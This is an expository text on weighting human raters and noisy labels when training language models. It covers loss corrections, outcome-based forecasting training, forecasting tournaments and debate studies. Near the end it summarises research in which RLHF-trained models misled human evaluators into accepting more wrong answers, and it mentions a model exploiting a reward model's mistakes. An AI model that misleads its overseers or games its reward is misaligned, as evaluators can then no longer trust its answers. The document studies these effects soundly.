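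In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used the Dawid-Skene method to prepare preference data from 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, who could prefer either answer or call a tie. The raters' average estimated accuracy was 65%, but the lowest estimates were mainly for raters who had judged very few comparisons. The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, up from 12% under simple averaging. The researchers dropped these ties, then gave more weight in training to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed.

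The researchers trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model. Llama-3-8B's win rate on a benchmark of hard questions rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Without the accuracy estimates it was 42.5%, so the estimates seem to have provided most of the benefit. The win rate of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on the same benchmark. These comparisons had no observed outcomes, so "accuracy" here means agreement with an estimated consensus. The experiment therefore can't show how much weighting raters by real outcomes would help.

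### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can correct for the errors without finding out which labels are wrong. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust a model's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Let ℓ(*y*) be the ordinary loss when the label is *y*, let *ȳ* be the opposite label, and suppose a share ε of labels are wrong. The corrected loss is

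$$\tilde{\ell}(y) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\bar{y})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is the surrogate-scoring formula with equal error rates, except that it scores a model in training instead of a rater. The label errors again cancel on average, so the model trains as if every label were right.

A simpler correction is to weight the labels differently. If raters reject 20% of true statements but approve only 10% of false ones, the paper's formula gives "true" labels a weight of 0.55 and "false" labels 0.45, because a "false" label is more likely to be a mistake. On artificial data, the corrected methods reached over 88% accuracy even when 40% of labels were wrong.

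Resolved statements give the developer an error rate for each rater, which is more useful than one rate for everybody. But, like surrogate scoring, the correction becomes very noisy when error rates are high. It also needs a fixed set of possible labels, so it suits "true" and "false" much better than a rater's written explanation of why a delivery will be late. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that written answers to open questions can be wrong in unlimited ways, so there is no short list of error rates to estimate.

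### How much harm wrong labels do

Experimenters usually test the effect of wrong preferences by reversing some labels at random. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) did this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, using 19,852 comparisons and a small language model. An automated judge then compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two models were equally good.

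| Training method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| DPO with a noise-corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, which adjusts each comparison separately | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO, the paper's own method | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss undid most of the damage at a 10% error rate but less than half of it at 30%, even though the researchers had supplied the exact rate. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO reduce or reverse a label's influence when it strongly conflicts with the partly trained model's predictions.

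Finding the wrong labels does not fully explain why these two methods worked. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and PLC-DPO did just as well while spreading its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed. Some of their advantage probably comes from making the model less confident in general, or from errors already present in the original data.

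Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a single label. Suppose 73% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and reversed labels are as common as sound ones. Even someone who knew the 73% figure would be wrong 27% of the time about whether a label was sound or reversed. A better algorithm can't reduce this error, but more raters or a later outcome would help.

Other experiments also found that moderate random noise does limited harm. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that when fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model was tested on a standard benchmark where guessing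 scores 0.50. It scored 0.80 after researchers replaced a quarter of its labels with random ones, and 0.76 after they replaced half. Far fewer than half of the labels in the second case were wrong, though, because random labels are often right by chance.

A small error in the reward model can grow when a language model trains against it. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a language model won 74.3% of comparisons when trained with a clean reward model, but 48.7% when the reward model had learned from data with 30% of the labels reversed. The second model's answers began to get worse late in training, probably because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

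Random reversals also do less harm than real mistakes. If raters prefer A 88% of the time and an experimenter reverses 30% of the labels, the labels still favor A 65% of the time. The reward model's margin for A shrinks from 2 to 0.63, so it still ranks A first. But if raters share a preference for confident wrong answers, the reward model will rank those answers first however many labels the developer collects.

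Studies of models trained on questions with definite answers show the same difficulty. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most results stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong answers, though this varied by model. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It rechecks supposedly wrong answers because some are right, and leaving those in would make training seem more robust to errors than it is.

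It is unclear how noisy real preference data is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons, are noisy. That would put them in the range where extra errors do serious harm. But some of this "noise" is probably honest disagreement between people with different tastes, and there are no outcomes to check the labels against.

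### Keeping records until the outcomes arrive

The developer can't apply late outcomes to judgements it didn't store. The routine that Han and colleagues use in FutureWorld, which saves each forecast with the reasoning behind it and fills in the reward later, would also suit human raters. For the supplier statements, the developer would need a longer version:

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
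| 31 December | Saves the prompt, the adviser's answer, the version of the adviser, and each rater's answer with the time |
| January | Trains a first reward model, with weights from the raters' older records |
| April | Enters the outcomes, updates the raters' records, and recalculates the labels of statements that still have no outcome |
| May | Retrains the reward model from the stored data and tests it on resolved statements kept out of training |

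The April recalculation can change labels that no outcome will confirm or refute. Suppose the four raters disagreed in the same way about Brandt, but the company never placed an order. In December, the developer knew nothing about the raters individually and assumed that each was right 70% of the time, so Petra's lone "true" had a 0.16 probability of being right. Once the April outcomes show that she is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, that probability rises to 0.73. The developer should keep the old label too, so that it can find out later why a model learned what it did.

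The adviser will probably have changed by April. This doesn't affect the label on "Norvik will deliver by 31 March", because whether the goods arrive doesn't depend on which version of the adviser made the statement. But the old version's answers are less useful for training the new one.

Importance sampling can correct for small changes to the model. If the new version is half as likely as the old one to write a given answer, the developer gives that answer half the weight in training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes using this correction for slight differences between the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model. Importance sampling works poorly for large changes. If the new version is 5% more likely to choose each of the 200 words in an answer, the answer's weight is about 17,000, and it will dominate training. After 90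 days, it is safer to use the outcomes to update the reward model and the raters' records, then have the new adviser write fresh answers.

Raters may also change over time as they learn from feedback, become tired or start copying an AI system. The developer should therefore weight each label by the rater's score on judgements made around the same time. If outcomes for December's statements arrive in April, they are still the best evidence about December's labels. For labels given in April, these results are slightly out of date, so the developer should also rely partly on recent checks with known answers. The developer can still reweight old labels from a rater who has left.

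### Training on the outcome instead

When the delivery note arrives, the developer could discard all four raters' answers and train on the actual outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on outcomes without any human labels. An automated system wrote questions from news articles, and the model made four attempts at forecasting the answer to each one. Training made the attempts that scored better than the average of the four more likely. All the events took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the test questions came from later months than the training questions.

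The Brier score improved by 27% on the 293 Metaculus questions. The calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, fell from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 automatically written questions, the Brier score improved by 19%, from 0.243 to 0.198. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped little, so the gains did not come only from averaging out random variation. The trained model also beat an untrained one about seven times its size.

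The evidence is encouraging, but Turtel and colleagues work for Lightning Rod Labs, which benefits if other developers adopt the method because its platform generates this kind of training data. Thinking Machines has a similar interest because it runs the training service used in its own report. That report, from March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a larger model on about 10,000 resolved questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where answering 0.5 to every question scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without Mantic's research and forecasting tools, the gain was only 3 points.

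In FutureWorld (April 2026), agents searched for their own evidence and answered questions that were still open. Han and colleagues trained three small models for eight days on 500 questions a day, then tested every daily version on another 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. But an average of 35.65% of questions had no usable result at the scheduled time and dropped out of training. Some of those events had been postponed or cancelled, so dropping them carries the same risk as voiding every cancelled order.

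The agents could also look up prediction markets, so they may have partly learned to find and copy a price. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut in October. Their agent practised on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket. It could search the web, read pages and consult financial data, but filters blocked market prices and anything published after each question's cut-off date. The reward was one minus the Brier score.

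Training reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to almost 100%. The agent also searched less. On 265 test questions, its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, an older but much larger model. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 0.5. The market's own prices, which the agent wasn't allowed to see, scored 0.189, so the agent's forecasts still contained less useful information than the prices.

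### The drift to extreme predictions

Training on outcomes can also make a model far too certain. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the Brier score as the reward. With GRPO, a standard training method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1.

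The Brier score is proper, so the reward was not the problem. Standard GRPO compares several attempts at the same question by subtracting the average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. This division hides how large each mistake was. For example, if an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model's two attempts are 0.9 and 1.0, the scaled rewards no longer show that 1.0 loses much more when the event doesn't happen than it gains when it does.

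| Result | Advantage of saying 1.0, in Brier score | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (90% of the time) | 0.01 better | 1.0 gets +1, 0.9 gets −1 |
| Event doesn't happen (10% of the time) | 0.19 worse | 1.0 gets −1, 0.9 gets +1 |

On average, a forecast of 1.0 has the worse Brier score by 0.01. But after the division, the margin is the same whether 1.0 scores better or worse, and it scores better nine times in ten, so training pushes the model towards certainty. When the researchers left out the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were at the extremes, though the model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched to Chinese. When they added penalties for such text and 100,000 more questions, 13.1% of forecasts were at the extremes. *Future-as-Label* also leaves out the division.

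Training on the same questions more than once causes a different problem, because the model starts to memorize the outcomes. Turtel and colleagues therefore used each question only once, in date order. Their best model, which combined seven forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain when a human forecast may be a better training label than the outcome. Suppose suppliers like Norvik deliver on time 70% of the time, and the raters' combined forecast is 0.8. The forecast's squared error against the true rate is 0.01. A single outcome is either 0 or 1, so its average squared error is 0.21. Averaging 21 similar outcomes gives an estimate about as accurate as the forecast, and averaging more gives a better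 one. The raters' forecasts are therefore more useful for rare events, such as a port closure, which have few similar outcomes to average, while outcomes are more useful for routine deliveries.

Training data can also combine human forecasts with outcomes. Lee and colleagues describe a project that counted a forecast as correct if it lay between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% would count. This rule rewards a model for improving on the human forecast without rewarding certainty.

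### What the raters still add

A developer could reasonably ask whether to keep the raters, since the gains from weighting them have so far been small. When a statement will resolve soon, the developer can use its outcome, which is often free, instead of the raters' labels. AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on many questions, so they could supply probabilities for the remaining statements at a much lower cost than raters.

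This argument is largely right for routine deliveries. The company has thousands of old delivery notes that a model can learn from, and paying four people to judge each new order would add little. The developer might keep only a few raters to check that the records are accurate.

The argument is weaker when the quality of an answer depends on more than its conclusion. If the adviser predicts that Norvik will deliver because it has confused Norvik with another company, training rewards the mistake if Norvik delivers on time. Lee and colleagues point out that models can earn rewards on yes-or-no questions without reasoning properly, and suggest extra rewards for consistent reasoning. A rater who reads the explanation could catch the confusion in December. An AI judge might catch it too, but could share the adviser's misunderstanding, so the developer would need some human checks to find out.

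Raters can also judge statements whose outcomes will be known too late to be useful, such as whether a supplier will survive a ten-year contract. Lee and colleagues suggest using a later forecast as the label for these. The developer could ask raters again after six months, when they would know about the supplier's new debts or lost customers, and train the adviser's original forecast towards the raters' updated one. The developer could weight these answers partly by each rater's record on shorter contracts, if skill on those carries over to longer ones.

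People also have to decide which questions are worth asking. *Curating the Future* found that training directly on questions generated from daily news made models worse, while careful selection from the same kind of material produced useful training data. Software can do part of the selection. FutureWorld uses a language model to remove unclear or unimportant questions, though one of its example questions is still whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. Someone has to decide how much more a question about a late pump housing matters to the purchasing staff than one about the weather in Dallas.

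## Judging whether a good record carries over to what cannot be checked

The purchasing manager wants to know whether Norvik would survive a ten-year contract. Petra puts the chance at 80%, while Omar, Lucia and Sven each say 50%. Petra has judged 90% of delivery statements correctly and the others 60%, so it seems natural to trust her here too. Many schemes for weighting raters rely on this step, using records on questions that resolve soon to decide whom to trust on questions that resolve too late or never.

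The step is sound only if all of these are true:

1. Petra's record reflects skill, not luck.
2. People who judge deliveries well also judge the other kind of question well.
3. Petra takes as much care when she knows that nobody will check.
4. The other question has a right answer.
5. Good and poor raters answer it differently. Otherwise, weighting them changes nothing.

A longer record helps only with luck. Suppose a rater's Brier score is better than the group's by *x* after *n* items, and raters differ in skill by the same amount on both kinds of question. If *r* is the correlation between true skill on one kind and true skill on the other, the rater's expected lead on the new kind is

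$$r \times \frac{n}{n+k} \times x$$

where *k* is the shrinkage constant for short records. With a *k* of 30, a lead of 0.05 after 100 items shrinks to 0.038. If *r* is 0.5, the expected lead on the new questions is 0.019, and if *r* is 0.1, it is 0.004. Even a record of unlimited length would raise that last figure only to 0.005.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022, partly to find out whether people who are more accurate on short-range questions tend to hold particular views about the distant future. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity over the rest of the century.

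Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic about the long run than the other group, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. A clear difference in accuracy on short-range forecasts might have given outsiders a reason to side with one group.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas,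 one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
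| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

However a developer had weighted the two groups, their combined average could not have exceeded 24.6%.

The experts' AI forecasts were closer to the outcomes, but that only weakly supports their long-run fears about AI. All four results depended on the same surprise, the speed of AI progress, so together they are little more evidence than one result would be. The experts also expected more change than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and that made them less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was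 $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. People who expect fast change in every field would do well on AI and badly on hydrogen, regardless of what they knew about either.

### What a correlation of zero means

The institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their beliefs about long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by their short-range records would therefore have barely changed the group's estimates of those risks.

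A lack of correlation between short-range accuracy and long-run forecasts doesn't show that forecasters who are accurate in the short range are no better at judging the long run. Suppose the true chance of some catastrophe is 5%. Half the good short-range forecasters say 4% and half say 6%, while half the poor ones say 1% and half say 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-range accuracy has no correlation with the long-run forecasts, yet the good forecasters are off by one percentage point and the poor ones by four. Conversely, if the good forecasters all said 2% and the poor ones all said 5%, the correlation would be strong, but the good forecasters would be wrong. The tournament could compare short-range accuracy only with the long-run forecasts themselves, because nobody yet knows how accurate those forecasts are.

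A real link could also have been too weak to detect. Several of the 38 questions depended on the speed of AI progress, so they were not independent. If they were equivalent to about ten independent questions, and *k* was 30, only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy would reflect skill, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant with 169 people. The participants were also all chosen for their expertise or past accuracy, which left less variation in skill to detect.

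*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a similar result from a survey about whether and when computers might have minds. The researchers measured how well participants predicted the answers of their own expert group, then tested whether this accuracy correlated with about 50 other answers. Only four correlations were statistically significant, and two or three would be expected by chance. The more accurate participants tended to expect faster growth in the number of digital minds, but predicting colleagues' opinions well does not show that someone is right about the subject.

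### Other topics and longer time spans

Skill seems to carry over between topics. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on many subjects. Atanasov and Himmelstein write that accurate forecasters also tend to do well on other quantitative and logical tasks. But the superforecasters' questions all took the same form and mostly resolved within a year. *How feasible is long range forecasting* notes that the results are compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but this is an extrapolation.

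Direct evidence about long periods is scarce. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

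| Average Brier score over all periods | Specialists in the topic | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the non-specialists, while the border specialists had no advantage. Errors grew with time on both topics, but 2.5 times as fast on borders. Tetlock and colleagues also note that expertise had given no advantage in shorter-range forecasts on the topics where accuracy fell faster. This is some reason to think that short-range results indicate on which topics long-range skill exists. However, the study compared specialists with non-specialists, so it can't show whether the individuals who did best over five years also did best over 25. It also covered few changes, with five new nuclear powers in 42 cases (some countries counted twice) and nine border changes in 40.

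Another difficulty is that when a catastrophe doesn't happen, whoever gave it the lowest probability scores best. In the 1997 group, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. But even if the true risk had been 13%, they would have had an 87% chance of scoring better. Had a war broken out, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

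Tetlock and colleagues ask whether the better forecasters' views should count for more in forecasts over 50 and 100 years. Here the weighting would hardly matter, because the specialists gave a 40% chance of nuclear war within a century and the others gave 42%.

Rethink Priorities analysed a larger collection of forecasts, 47,548 predictions from the public website PredictionBook. People who had made more than 100 predictions had an average Brier score of 0.153, compared with 0.245 for people who had made only one. Predictions about events more than five years away scored better than those about the next year, at 0.140 against 0.162. The long-range questions were probably easier, so the scores aren't a reliable measure of how accuracy changes as people forecast further ahead.

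For questions in the same data that took more than a year to resolve, events that people gave more than a 60% chance happened less often than predicted. Every group made this mistake, from beginners to the most practised. Giving the best forecasters more weight can't remove an error they share with everyone else, though a statistical correction might.

### Judges scored against hidden answers

People who oversee AI systems face a related problem when the system has information they lack. Researchers can study this problem by hiding the answer to a question from a human judge, then scoring the judge's verdict against that answer.

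In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had judges answer questions about science fiction stories they could not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story argued for different answers and could quote short passages. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

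Judges assigned a probability to each answer and decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. They appeared on a leaderboard but earned the same hourly wage whatever their score. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

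The judges also seemed to differ in skill. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. If each judged 18, someone with 84% accuracy would have about a 4% chance of getting all 18 right. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain both perfect records, though it could, since these two judges were singled out only after the results were known.

We don't know whether these two judges would do well on other subjects. The stories were fictional, so nearly all the judges started without an opinion, and the researchers did not test political or ethical questions. The judges also learned the right answer after every debate. The high scores show that people can judge carefully without being paid for accuracy. They don't show that people would do so if nobody were going to score them.

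Later experiments used questions on which people already had opinions. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among those who heard from a single adviser, people with mainstream beliefs went from slightly above the group's average (63.4%) to below it (55.9%). Part of this could be chance, but it suggests that people who judge best unaided may not judge best after hearing a persuasive argument.

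In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the topic. A debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single adviser did not help.

Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the participants may have done no better than guessing. Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment can't show whether an individual's skill carries over.

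Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. In the groups that judged the debated question, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of answers given with at least 85% confidence. Confidence could help a developer who has no record for a rater, but only 27.6% of answers were given with that much confidence.

Extra assistance may help judges less when the AI they consult is already accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that judges with extra assistance did no better overall than judges who only consulted a highly accurate model. Studies in which the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time may therefore overstate how much debate would help in ordinary use.

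### When the answers become more persuasive

A record can also stop being useful because the AI system changes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to check answers about long passages, and ten students had ten minutes each to check computer programs. The evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement about a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one.

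| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted | Evaluators who got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

The model's accuracy barely improved. Less effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the change, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

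An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, so a weight learned from the earlier answers would have the wrong sign. If a developer had found that an evaluator was right 57.1% of the time on those answers, the log-odds formula for combining votes would give that evaluator a weight of 0.29. On the later answers, where the evaluator is right 41.5% of the time, the correct weight would be −0.34. Adding more evaluators like this at the earlier weight would make the combined label more certain and more often wrong. The best evaluators might still have been better than the rest, but Wen and colleagues do not report whether the ranking changed.

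Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues trained their model. The training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passages, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic in human evaluation.

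The original figures therefore probably exaggerate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, in which evaluators did judge the second set of answers less accurately. For a rater's record, that drop in accuracy matters more than why the answers became more persuasive. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language. A developer should treat each major new version of its adviser as a new kind of item until raters have some results on it.

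### Judgements about values

Suppose the ten-year contract with Norvik might cause a foundry to close in the town where the company's present supplier is based. Petra's record may be relevant to how likely the closure is, which is a separate question from how much it would matter. If the developer also used her log-odds weight when judging how much it would matter, her opinion would count more than five times as much as Omar's because she is good at predicting deliveries.

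If she knows more than Omar about what happens to towns that lose a foundry, the developer can share what she knows with all the raters and ask them again, without giving her values extra weight.

Selecting raters for consistency instead has the same problem, because it also changes whose values count. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often answer questions about values without holding a settled opinion. Consistency may show that an opinion is stable, but not that it is right. *How generalizable is good judgment* describes a study of experienced golfers in which accuracy correlated strongly with a combined measure of consistency and discrimination. However, anyone can see whether a putt goes in, and there is no similar way to check an opinion about values.

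### Holding out one class of items

A developer can measure how well skill carries over among its own raters by pretending that one class of checkable items can't be checked. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation*, note that existing methods select workers by their results on tasks with known answers, even though nobody knows beforehand how closely those results relate to a new task. The test works as follows:

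1. Sort the resolved items into classes, such as certificates, 90-day deliveries and forecasts of whether a supplier will still be trading in a year.
2. Set one class aside, such as the one-year forecasts.
3. Calculate each rater's weight from the other classes only.
4. Combine the raters' forecasts on the held-out class, once with these weights and once with equal weights.
5. Compare the two Brier scores, then repeat the test with each of the other classes held out.

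It helps to add a third set of weights, based on the held-out class itself. The developer calculates these on half of the items and tests them on the other half, then swaps the halves. For 200 one-year forecasts, the results might be:

| Source of the weights | Brier score of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.200 |
| Deliveries and certificates | 0.194 |
| Other one-year forecasts | 0.188 |

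Here the records on deliveries and certificates improve the score half as much as one-year records would. If the difference between the first two scores has a standard deviation of 0.04 per item, the standard error of the mean difference over 200 items is 0.0028, so the improvement of 0.006 is just over two standard errors. The improvement would be less certain if items shared a cause, such as a recession that bankrupts many suppliers.

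The choice of which class to hold out matters more than the arithmetic. Holding out deliveries from one region while keeping those from another would show only that similar questions need similar skills. For the ten-year contract, the developer should hold out the forecasts that took longest to resolve. To find out whether records carry over when the adviser changes, it should hold out the new version's answers. Comparisons should use judgements made at about the same time, because raters' performance can vary with the time of day or week. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) repeated its test of unassisted raters alongside each new set of experiments for this reason.

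As in the test of the April bonus, the developer can also pay a random half of the raters a flat fee for the held-out class, to see whether they take the same care when accuracy doesn't affect their pay.

The questions in every held-out class can be checked, so the test supports only cautious extrapolation to questions that cannot. If the improvement falls from 0.006 on one-year forecasts to 0.002 on three-year ones, the developer has little reason to rely heavily on delivery records for a ten-year question. It might take a fifth of each rater's weight from the record and the rest from an equal split. Norvik's estimated chance of surviving the contract would then be 60%, compared with 69% using the record alone and 57.5% using an equal split alone.
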